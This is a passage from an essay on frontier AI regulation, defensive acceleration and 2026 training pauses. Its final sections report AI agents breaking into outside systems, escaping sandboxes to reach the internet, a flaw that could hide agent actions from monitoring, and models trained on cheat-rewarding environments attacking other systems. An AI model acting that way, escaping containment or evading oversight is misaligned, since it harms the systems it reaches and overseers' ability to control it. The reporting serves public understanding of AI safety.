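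Such arrangements are easier to cheat. A 2015 programming contest invited entrants to hide sabotage in software for checking that a dismantled object was a nuclear warhead. The winning program could mistake an object with very little fissile material for a real warhead. Tabarrok adds that the most dangerous countries are the least likely to obey. North Korea might ignore a ban on a cheaper way of enriching uranium with lasers, even though General Electric would comply.

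Bostrom objects that all such measures protect people only against dangers somebody has thought of, and perhaps only for a time. He is right, and anyone who rejects a world state has to accept some of that risk. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which allows members to withdraw on three months' notice, and tested a bomb three years later. A world government could have forbidden it to leave, but would have had the same power over every other country.

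## Frontier AI laws from SB 1047 to 2026

A state can impose safety rules on a few AI companies without a world government. Between 2024 and 2026, legislators in California, New York and Illinois wrote laws aimed at catastrophes that the most capable AI models might cause, and the European Union's rules for general-purpose models took effect. Many accelerationists fought these laws. The laws are a good test of whether a government can reduce catastrophic risk with a narrow rule.

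### California's first attempt

California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The final version, *Senate Bill No. 1047* (California Legislature, 2024), covered any AI model whose training used more than 10²⁶ computing operations and cost more than $100 million. It also covered any model made by retraining a covered model, if the retraining used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million.

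Before training such a model, a developer had to protect it against theft, build in the ability to shut it down, and publish a safety protocol. Before releasing it, the developer had to assess whether it could cause a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The bill forbade release if this risk was unreasonable. It also required yearly outside audits and reports of safety incidents within 72 hours. Companies that rented out large computing clusters had to identify any customer who used enough computing power to train a covered model.

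The attorney general could seek damages and a fine of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first violation, and up to 30 percent for later ones. For a model with $100 million in computing costs, the maximum fines were $10 million and $30 million. The fines applied only if the violation caused death, injury or loss of property, or posed an imminent threat to public safety.

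Andreessen Horowitz, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill. OpenAI warned that it would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li predicted that developers would stop releasing open models because they might be blamed for what strangers did with them. The final text partly addressed this concern. It limited the shutdown duty to copies the developer controlled, and it made anyone who spent enough on retraining a model responsible for the result. But the original developer still had to take reasonable care over cheaper modifications, and nobody can withdraw a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Her prediction was therefore plausible for open models that came close to being dangerous.

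Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but objected that a model's size is a poor measure of its danger. He argued that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous, while the bill would apply strict rules to large models even when they did something trivial. He wanted the law to consider whether a system was deployed in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data.

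His two complaints are in tension, since covering small models would have applied the law to far more developers. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that restrictions on use are unenforceable once someone has developed an unsafe system. He is right about a model that can help design a virus, because a person planning mass murder will not obey the terms of use. Newsom's approach works better for a hospital's diagnostic software, since the hospital has good reason to comply.

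### The laws that followed

Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) reports that critics of SB 1047 had objected to its new liability, its shutdown requirement and its checks on cloud customers. SB 53 has none of these and does not require audits. Its main duties apply only to "large frontier developers", which have more than $500 million in yearly revenue. They must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks.

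However, each company sets its own thresholds for what counts as dangerous, so a company with a weak framework can comply by following it. Nothing in the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) forbids the release of a dangerous model. SB 53 mainly requires disclosure, though it also prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk and protects employees who report dangers.

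New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act reached its final form in March 2026, with amendments that brought its definitions closer to California's (Mondaq, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, 2026). In July, Illinois enacted SB 315, the first state law to require a yearly independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

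The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, poses a "systemic risk", and it places additional duties on the model's developer.

| Law | Scope | Trigger | Main duties | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California, vetoed) | Developers of covered models, and operators of large computing clusters | More than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | Shutdown ability, safety protocol, yearly audit, no release at unreasonable risk, incident reports within 72 hours | 10% of computing cost, then 30%, plus damages |
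| SB 53 (California, in force since January 2026) | Frontier developers, with most duties only above $500 million in revenue | More than 10²⁶ operations, including later retraining | Safety framework, report on each new model, incident reports within 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act (New York, from January 2027) | As in SB 53, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | More than 10²⁶ operations | As in SB 53, plus registration, with incident reports within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million |
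| SB 315 (Illinois, from January 2027) | As in SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations | As in SB 53, plus a yearly outside audit from 2028, with incident reports within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act (general-purpose models) | Providers of general-purpose models in the EU | Extra duties above 10²⁵ operations | Documentation and a summary of training data; for systemic risk, also evaluation, risk reduction, security and incident reports | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

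The American fines are small. A $1 million fine is 0.005 percent of annual revenue for a company with $20 billion in sales, whereas the EU could fine the same company $600 million. A large company could treat the American fines as a business expense, although it might lose far more money through lawsuits and lost sales if it were publicly found to have broken its own safety rules.

SB 53 names the activity it covers, and a state can enforce it. Its trigger, the amount of computation, is less exact because it is only a rough sign of danger. The law also has no end date. Starting in January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions, but only the legislature can change them.

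### Thresholds and Ball's alternative

A fixed computing threshold works less well over time. As computing power gets cheaper, a growing number of ordinary models will cross it. Developers also learn to get the same results with less computation, so dangerous models may fall below it. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, an ability that now takes 10²⁶ operations would take 10²⁵ in a little over two years.

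SB 1047 would have required a state agency to revise the law's thresholds every year. This would have kept them current but also let officials widen their own jurisdiction. SB 53 leaves revisions to the legislature, which is slower but easier for voters to control.

The policy analyst Dean Ball, who helped write President Trump's AI Action Plan, would regulate companies instead of models. In an interview with the podcaster Robert Wiblin in September 2025, he suggested that the rules apply to companies that spend more than a set amount on research and development. Such spending is tax-deductible, so companies already track it and are more likely to overstate it than to hide it. Supervisors would examine a company's practices, as bank supervisors do, instead of approving each product, as the FDA does with drugs. This suits AI systems because they change constantly.

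SB 53's $500 million revenue test is a step towards Ball's idea, but revenue is a worse measure than research spending. Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had raised about $3 billion by 2025 without selling a product. With no revenue, such a company would escape SB 53's main duties however powerful its model became, but Ball's test would probably cover it.

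Downloading an open model and removing its safeguards costs very little, so neither test covers a small group that does this. Ball accepts that some malicious people will get through and would rely on further defences, such as DNA suppliers that screen orders and monitoring that detects new pathogens early.

### Small firms and large ones

Adam Thierer, of the free-market R Street Institute, defends "permissionless innovation". Like More's proactionary principle, it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict a technology. Critics of regulation also fear that complicated rules protect large companies, which can afford lawyers and withstand delays.

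Europe's data protection law, the GDPR, gives some support to this fear. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues found in 2022 that about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared after it took effect, and that the number of new apps fell by half. But the GDPR applies to nearly everyone who handles Europeans' personal data, including a student with one app, while SB 53's main duties apply to a few very large companies. The legislature said it wanted to avoid burdening smaller firms. SB 53 also doesn't require anyone to get permission to train or release a model, so it is compatible with much of what Thierer wants.

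SB 53 may still benefit large companies. Anthropic supported the bill, according to a California Assembly analysis. In October 2025 the White House AI adviser David Sacks accused the company of using fear to capture its regulators. The main developers had already published safety frameworks voluntarily, so the law added little to Anthropic's costs while requiring its rivals to publish them too. This helps Anthropic against careless competitors of similar size, but not much against startups, which are mostly exempt. The industry groups TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represent many large technology companies, opposed the bill unless the legislature amended it.

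### Regulators that want more

Ball warned Wiblin that early rules are hard to reverse because companies and officials adapt to them. A government that has prepared for rogue AI may also neglect a more serious problem, such as the concentration of power in a few companies. He also expects professions to use AI regulators to protect their jobs, so a rule meant to prevent a pandemic might end up creating an agency that mostly shields therapists or screenwriters from competition.

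Some of the evidence supports him. In September 2026, months before the RAISE Act was due to take effect, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, was already considering adding emergency shutdown mechanisms, according to Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026). The new state office that administers the act can add reporting requirements by regulation. In November, California published recommendations for more safety legislation, which *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) called expansive. They included continuing oversight of developers and powers to respond to emergencies. Wiener had said in February that compulsory audits might return under the next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

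But these proposals still concern catastrophic risks from frontier models, and a legislature may have good reason to do more as models become more capable. It would be more worrying if New York's office began to regulate homework or advertising. Legislatures can also weaken AI laws, as Colorado did. In 2024 it passed a broad AI law that dealt with discrimination. In May 2026, facing lawsuits from the US Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI, it replaced that law with a weaker one based on notices to consumers.

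### Tabarrok's distrust of governments

In *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, Tabarrok (2024) extends his distrust of a world state to ordinary governments. He thinks politicians consider only their own countries and terms of office, which makes them poorly suited to protecting all humanity from a shared danger.

A commenter objected that companies consider only the next quarter's profits. Tabarrok replied with the example of a farmer about to retire. Unlike a politician about to leave office, the farmer has an asset to sell, and he will not exhaust the soil in his last season, because that would lower the price of the farm.

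This is a good argument about damage that reduces the value of a company. It fails when the damage is much greater than the company's value, since the owners can lose no more than that. Tabarrok acknowledged that companies' incentives are badly misaligned in important ways, and said the issue was whether governments could be relied on to improve them.

Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, said in the discussion that strong regulation might lead to totalitarianism. He added that it might also put governments in charge of making AI systems pursue the right goals, which they might do worse than companies. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had recently left OpenAI, answered that he did not want more regulation in general. At a minimum, he wanted companies to publish what their internal systems could do and to justify their claims of safety. His most ambitious proposal was a single United Nations project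 to build advanced AI, in which countries would vote on each major training run.

Ngo's fears apply directly to the United Nations project but hardly apply to Kokotajlo's minimum, which resembles SB 53, because reading a company's safety report gives a government very little control over AI.

Another commenter pointed out that leaving companies unregulated does not stop governments from developing AI. The state laws do little to stop this either. SB 53 excludes the federal government's lawful activity from its definition of catastrophic risk, and it does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. Anyone who shares Tabarrok's fear should therefore want separate limits on military and police use of AI, which repealing SB 53 would not provide.

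### The campaign for federal preemption

Many opponents of these laws want Congress to override them, or "preempt" them. In 2024, Thierer proposed a "learning period" during which states could not regulate AI. In 2025, House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. A second attempt to attach preemption to an unrelated bill also failed.

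In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband money. The Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026) reported that the White House then asked Congress to legislate, arguing that states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development". Two months later, the administration was considering whether to require government clearance before companies released certain frontier models, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*. Such a rule would restrict developers far more than SB 53 does.

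The campaign is well funded. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the first backers of Leading the Future, a group of political committees that started in August 2025 with more than $100 million. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act who was running for Congress. Meta set up its own political committees. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports AI safeguards.

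Preemption seems to conflict with the accelerationists' praise of competition between jurisdictions. If governments discover good rules by competing, California and Texas should be free to try different ones. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, defended state laws in December 2026 by calling the states "laboratories of democracy".

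Supporters of preemption answer that AI is an interstate market. A company trains a model once and offers it everywhere, and the RAISE Act applies to any frontier model that operates in New York, wherever its developer is based. A company that moves to Texas must still comply unless it stops serving customers in New York. Competition between states depends on people being able to leave, but here the strictest large state can set the rule for the whole country. But American courts do not always treat such effects as unlawful. In 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small pens, even though almost all of the affected pigs lived in other states.

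The claim that companies face an unmanageable patchwork is weaker, at least for frontier models. CCIA counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, but very few concerned catastrophic risk. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the laws in California, New York and Illinois are substantially harmonized and together amount to a national standard. A developer that reports every incident within 72 hours will also meet California's 15-day deadline. Matt Schruers, the head of CCIA, gave a better example of conflicting requirements in the December debate when he said that some online safety laws require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the data they would need to do it. Congress could resolve contradictions like these without cancelling rules that are compatible.

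A single federal rule would not satisfy Hayek's followers either, because it would leave no differing state laws to compare. Fiefia would let states handle fraud, deepfakes and children's safety, and have the federal government deal with catastrophic risks that cross state borders. His division makes sense because better laws in Texas would not protect Texans from a pandemic that began in another state.

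### The position in December 2026

Congress had still not passed a preemption law by the beginning of December. In June, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan had published a draft that would have stopped states from regulating AI development for three years. In return, large developers would have faced audits every six months and fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), both the freeze and the federal duties would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them. Unlike SB 53, the draft had an end date, but Fiefia objected to the length of the freeze, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI".

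Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. It would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. Then the November elections gave Democrats majorities in both houses of the next Congress. Trahan has since proposed "floor preemption", which would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). A floor would let states experiment with stricter rules but not looser ones, so it would suit safety advocates much better than accelerationists.

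For now, SB 53 remains in force, and the New York and Illinois laws are due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The executive order cannot repeal them. Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, argues that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

### Measured effects

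Most of these laws are so new that there is little direct evidence of what they cost or achieve. CCIA estimates that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, including about $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster adoption. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the estimate depends on the group's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, so it cannot show what the frontier laws cost.

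Complying with SB 53 is probably cheap for a company that already published a safety framework. Such a company can meet the reporting duty for a new model with its usual technical document, if that contains the required information. Such laws are also not very expensive for states to run. New York has budgeted $10.4 million to implement the RAISE Act, according to Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ*. In Illinois, audits will add to developers' costs starting in 2028.

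Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score, has kept rising at about 14 to 15 points a year, with no visible slowdown. This counts against predictions that such laws would bring American AI to a halt, but progress might have been faster without SB 53. The law covers nearly all the leading American developers, so there is no similar group to compare them with. A small effect would also be hard to see, because delaying every release by a month would lower the index by only about 1.2 points at any given time and leave its growth rate unchanged. An effect on investment would be just as hard to detect while so much money is flowing into AI.

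Europe offers a clearer case of a delayed release. In 2024 Meta withheld from the EU a model that could handle images as well as text, citing unpredictable regulation. But its main dispute with European regulators at the time was over its use of personal data for training, and the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models had not yet taken effect.

The benefits are even harder to measure, since nobody can count the catastrophes that a safety framework prevented. Better information about near misses should come from the yearly summaries that California must publish from January 2027, which will cover the critical incidents it has reviewed, with company names removed. New York must begin similar reports a year later.

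## Defensive acceleration as a third position

Supporters of defensive acceleration, or d/acc, put more effort into protecting people from harm than into preventing it at its source, as legislators try to do when they regulate frontier AI. D/acc supporters agree with Andreessen that slowing technology causes deaths, and with Bostrom that some inventions could be disastrous. They would therefore try to change the order in which technologies arrive rather than the overall speed.

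### Remedies before dangers

In a 2002 paper on existential risk, Bostrom introduced differential technological development, a policy of delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he conjectured that unless research more or less stops, people will eventually acquire every important capability that is physically possible. On that view, dangerous technologies will arrive, but people can still influence whether remedies arrive first.

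The physicist Michael Nielsen, in *Which Future?* (2026), thinks people have more choice than that about which technologies get built. Simple inventions may be nearly inevitable, but the number of possible designs grows so quickly with complexity that nobody will ever build most of them. If he is right, restraint can sometimes prevent a danger permanently, and the part of Bostrom's principle that calls for delaying dangerous technologies is worth more than it seems.

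### Buterin's version

In *My techno-optimism* (Buterin, 2023), Ethereum founder Vitalik Buterin replied to Andreessen's manifesto that technology has done enormous good but does not develop in the right direction through markets alone. He cites the Montreal Protocol as an example of a deliberate choice. Another of his examples is solar panels, which became cheap partly because worry about the climate led governments and companies to pay for decades of research.

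Buterin sorts defensive technologies by what they protect. In the physical world, he separates large-scale defence, such as supplies and communications that survive a war, from defence against disease. In the digital world, he separates cyber defence, where people can agree on who the attacker is, from "info-defense", where they can't. Stopping a thief from hacking into a digital wallet is cyber defence because nearly everyone agrees he is the attacker. Countering misinformation is info-defense because people disagree about what counts as misinformation. For this he admires Community Notes, a feature of the social network X that shows corrections approved by users from across the political spectrum.

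Buterin also wants these defensive tools to work without a central authority. He argues that Switzerland could leave most power to its cantons partly because its mountains made it hard to invade. Where attack is easy, people look for a strong protector, who may then stay in charge permanently. Defence can also reduce the need for coercion, since a country that can produce vaccines quickly has less reason to punish people for spreading a virus. Buterin wants to limit the damage a weapon can do, rather than find the person making it, as Bostrom's surveillance system would.

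Superintelligence is the hard case for Buterin because it might leave no survivors. He distrusts the idea of a single world project to build it, and in all nine of his small online polls, most respondents preferred a ten-year delay for everyone to a ten-year lead for any one organization. But he also doubts that many rival AIs would keep one another in check. The leading program for running Ethereum's network once had a share above 70 percent, and getting that share below 45 percent took a deliberate effort. He hopes people will merge with AI, first through brain-computer interfaces and perhaps later by uploading their minds. This is much more speculative than the rest of his programme.

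### If AI arrives too soon

AI safety researchers objected that Buterin assumed he had decades, and that the defences would not be ready if human-level AI was three years away and superintelligence another three. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) called this the most compelling criticism he had received and described two measures he would accept.

The first is legal liability for damage, which he would place on the users of AI and on the companies that build it or offer it as a service. He suggests extending liability to the owners of any equipment that an AI hijacks to cause a catastrophe. A laboratory would then have a strong reason to secure its DNA synthesizer, even though it could never pay for the damage from a pandemic.

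If liability were not enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for one or two years. A component in each industrial AI chip would let it run only with weekly signatures from three international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The same signatures would work for every chip, so nobody could shut down a rival's machines while keeping their own running. Consumer computers would be exempt.

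This would be a good safeguard against favouritism, but any one of the three bodies could stop the world's AI data centres, including those that hospitals and banks had come to rely on, by refusing to sign. Buterin calls both measures stopgaps because he thinks a laptop will probably be able to do in five years what a supercomputer can do now.

### Cleaner air and earlier warning

Buterin's most practical example is airborne disease. Nineteenth-century engineers defeated cholera by cleaning the water supply, and he would like to do the same for indoor air. Balvi, a fund he set up after a cryptocurrency windfall in 2021, has paid for research on far-ultraviolet light and for air filters in several countries. He also recommends testing sewage for pathogens.

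Far-ultraviolet light, with a wavelength of about 222 nanometres, kills airborne microbes. The outermost layer of skin and the eye's tear film absorb most of it, so the lamps can run while people are in the room. In 2022 Ewan Eadie and colleagues released bacteria into a room-sized chamber with three air changes an hour. Five lamps reduced the live airborne bacteria by 98.4 percent, equivalent to adding 184 air changes an hour. In 2024 Manuela Buonanno and colleagues reported a 99.8 percent reduction in airborne virus in a room at Columbia University where staff clean mouse cages. The lamps produce some ozone, so the rooms still need ventilation.

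Showing that cleaner air prevents illness is harder. Andrew Shoubridge and colleagues tested conventional ultraviolet units, which use a different wavelength, in Australian care homes. In 2025 they reported about 12 percent fewer respiratory infections over the whole trial, but the difference in their main comparison could have been due to chance. Filters remove the particles that carry viruses, and a good one catches more than 99.9 percent of the particles in the air that passes through it. A 2024 trial put filters in the bedrooms of Australian care-home residents, who could still catch infections elsewhere, such as in the dining room. The residents with filters had fewer infections, but that difference could also have been due to chance.

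During a measles epidemic near Philadelphia in 1941, about 13 percent of susceptible children in classrooms with ultraviolet lamps fell ill, compared with 54 percent in classrooms without them. A later trial in rural New York found much less benefit, probably because the children also spent a long time together on school buses.

Testing sewage can give an early warning, though it doesn't stop anyone from being infected. In 2022 British scientists found poliovirus in London's sewage before anyone there had been paralysed, and the government offered children an additional vaccine dose. Routine tests detect only known pathogens. To detect a new one, a laboratory has to sequence all the genetic material in a sample, which costs far more.

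Defences against infectious disease have been deployed unevenly. New York City promised two air purifiers for every public classroom in 2021. In 2023 the American engineering society ASHRAE published a standard for controlling infectious particles in buildings, but it is voluntary unless a government adopts it. Far-ultraviolet lamps are on sale but still rare. The United States has tested sewage at more than a thousand sites, although the Trump administration proposed in 2025 to cut the programme's funding by about four-fifths. A 2024 European Union law requires member states to set up similar monitoring.

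None of these measures restricts research, and they work whether a virus came from an animal, an accident or a terrorist. They also don't have to be everywhere to help. Suppose each infected person would otherwise infect 2.5 others, and the equipment removes 80 percent of the risk in rooms that have it. If half of all transmission takes place in such rooms, each person infects 1.5 others. Starting from a single case, the tenth round of infections then includes about 58 people instead of 9,500. Stopping the outbreak would require equipment where three-quarters of transmission takes place, or other precautions to make up the difference. Buterin imagines a pandemic in 2042 that ends because the air is already well filtered and because 60 percent of people wear masks when an air tester beeps and stay at home when they test positive.

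### Resilience instead of nonproliferation

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor recommend similar policies but don't share Buterin's fear of superintelligence. In *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025), they compare AI to earlier general technologies such as electricity and regard a catastrophe caused by a misaligned AI as speculative. They reject nonproliferation and, like Wildavsky, prefer resilience, which for them includes preparing society in advance to limit and absorb harm.

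One of their examples is a fraudulent email. A model asked to write a persuasive message cannot distinguish a salesman from a thief, so training it to refuse will either block honest users or fail to stop dishonest ones. Email filters, secure browsers and trained staff work better, and they also stop fraud committed without AI. Similarly, a supplier that screens orders for dangerous DNA protects people whether or not the customer used AI.

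Many of the measures Narayanan and Kapoor propose, such as early-warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government, would help however AI develops. Others, including the release of open models, would help if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligence harder to control. They advise governments to pursue this second group cautiously and be ready to change course. That offers little protection with open models, because nobody can recall them once they are released.

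Narayanan, in slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, wrote of preparations for catastrophic risks, "We have work to do but we’re on track." The two men were less optimistic in 2026, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* They still prefer resilience, but they do not expect a smooth transition by default, and they think cyberattacks pose a real risk to schools, hospitals and power grids. They also allow that restricting access to the most advanced systems might help briefly, but they estimate that open models are only months behind the best closed ones, so defenders would have to work fast.

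They think governments neglect resilience because it requires legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, whereas a president acting alone can restrict a few companies. Researchers, however, are paying resilience more attention. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a research agenda for AI safety, has a separate chapter on societal resilience.

### Which technologies count as defensive

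Many tools help both attackers and defenders. *Trust Everything*, an essay sympathetic to secure technology, warns that a new cryptographic protocol could let attackers coordinate unnoticed. A program that finds flaws in software can help the software's owner fix them or help a thief exploit them. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that such programs usually favour defenders, who can search their own systems first. That is probably true of a large software company, but a small hospital may take months to install a fix that already exists.

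Partial coverage also helps less against hackers than against a biological virus. A hospital that fixes nine of its ten serious software flaws can still lose its records through the tenth. Better methods of proving that software is correct could close many of these gaps, but *Defensive technologies for a world with digital minds* points out that physical objects can never be perfectly secure, since even a fairly weak laser can eventually cut through ordinary matter.

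Someone must also decide which projects to fund. Owocki (2026), in *The d/acc Ecosystem*, says the movement needs a way to identify which projects actually reduce harm. Buterin would ask jurors to make small comparisons, such as which of two projects contributed more to a third, and let competing AI models fill in the remaining answers. He cites a study in which people offered about $80 to save birds whether there were 2,000 or 200,000, which suggests that people answer large questions poorly.

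Buterin's method distributes money to good projects, but differential development also involves slowing bad ones. He once proposed letting donors to an Ethereum funding scheme pay to reduce a project's grant, and many people hated the idea. He admits that decentralized groups find it very hard to deal with things that harm others, and to restrain AI he turns instead to three international bodies.

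### Safety work that speeds up AI

Nielsen objects that some safety research brings the danger closer. AI companies train their models to follow instructions and avoid offensive answers, partly because they fear losing control of them. The same training makes the models more useful to customers. In 2016 Microsoft released a chatbot, Tay, which quickly learned racial slurs from its users and became a public embarrassment. Better training methods helped later companies avoid such failures, and Nielsen argues that these methods therefore sped up the adoption of AI.

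Nielsen doubts that AI models' safeguards will last as long as their capabilities. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on about 128,000 genomes, left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes humans, other animals and plants. But they released the model openly, so someone could train it further on those viruses. A group led by the biologist Kevin Esvelt spent only a few hundred dollars retraining an open language model to make it far more helpful to someone seeking a pandemic virus. Nielsen thinks the deeper problem is that anyone who understands biology well enough to design a safe gene therapy also understands much of what makes a virus dangerous.

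This is a strong objection to counting every improvement in a model's behaviour as defence. It is weaker against research that could stop a model's release, such as a test for dangerous abilities, and it hardly applies to air filters. It applies to Buterin's plan for merging people with AI, since Nielsen thinks brain-computer interfaces could also speed up the technological race.

Nielsen would rather secure the world outside the model, just as societies protect buildings from fire rather than making matches that can't burn a house down. By 2014, the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year on fire safety, including on safer materials and compliance with the fire code. The comparison supports d/acc, but it also shows that defence can be expensive and compulsory. Requiring landlords to install air filters, for example, restricts their freedom even though it lets every scientist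 go on working.

Fire codes also took a long time to develop, and Nielsen warns that institutions often build defences more slowly than technology advances. Suppose AI research will produce both a new kind of attack and a defence against it in ten years, but installing the defence takes another ten. If the risk of disaster is 1 percent a year during that gap, the total risk is nearly 10 percent. Doubling the speed of research brings both inventions forward by five years and leaves the gap unchanged. Installing the defence twice as fast would halve the gap, and so would delaying only the attack by five years.

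Air filters already exist, so a government can start improving its defences against airborne disease by buying them. This is technological progress that reduces risk, and neither Andreessen nor Ord has a reason to oppose it. But no defence against a hostile superintelligence exists yet. If such a superintelligence could arrive before the defence does, Buterin's position implies slowing AI itself, which is why his fallback is to cut computing power.

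## Pausing frontier AI training in 2026

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their own work on frontier models for a few weeks at a time, though nobody has cut the world's computing power as Buterin suggested. Others want a longer pause that binds every developer. Opponents reply that only a worldwide police state could make it last.

### What the companies stopped

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet, then gradually resumed the work. On 7 August it said it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in its next model, Astra. It paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release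 of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

The best-known pause concerned reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error to earn rewards. OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped this training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It used the time to isolate its research computers and extend its monitoring. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued, while the largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), dated 1 September, announced that Astra would be released soon, although some experimental runs were still on hold. The release began on 3 September.

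About three weeks after the large run restarted, a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI then suspended reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models for 11 days, until 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

In July, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during evaluations. It paused cyber evaluations of unreleased models. It also paused reinforcement learning in its riskier environments (sets of practice tasks) for several weeks. Most of this training had resumed by the end of August, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

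On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a different kind of delay, according to Lotz's *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026). Anthropic had postponed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data, from November until at least January. Amodei said no incident had caused the delay. He wanted to protect the model better against theft and to improve its alignment, meaning that it behaves as its developers intend. He said he would extend the delay if progress was too slow. Smaller research runs continued, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Anthropic also suspended public releases of new frontier models. Google did not slow down, and released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With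 A Press Office* (2026).

### What the pauses found

Both companies found serious faults while work was stopped. In September OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents escaped and reached the live internet through previously unknown software flaws, which OpenAI fixed before it resumed training.

In the spring, Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10 percent of them. Some environments could be solved only by cheating. To study the effects of such flaws, its researchers trained a model on 80 environments that rewarded cheating. In simulations, this model tended to break out of its sandbox (an isolated computing environment) and attack other systems. It misbehaved more than it had before this training, and more than several of Anthropic's public models. So time spent repairing environments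 probably makes models safer, though Anthropic ran the experiment on its own models and says that cheating in training is not the only cause of misbehaviour.

These pauses resemble grounding an aircraft after a crash. People survived the error, noticed it and could trace its causes, so the companies could learn from it as Postrel and Wildavsky recommend. A company that stops its own experiment also bears most of the resulting loss, and its rivals can continue.

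The weakness is that each company decides for itself when it has learned enough. OpenAI's first pause did not prevent the September escape. In October the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported more flaws in its internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Helen Toner argued in August that pacing should mean giving laboratories "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards rather than imposing a fixed delay. Someone outside the laboratory then has to check whether it meets those standards, or the laboratory will tend to set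 the time according to commercial pressure.

### Proposals to slow the whole field

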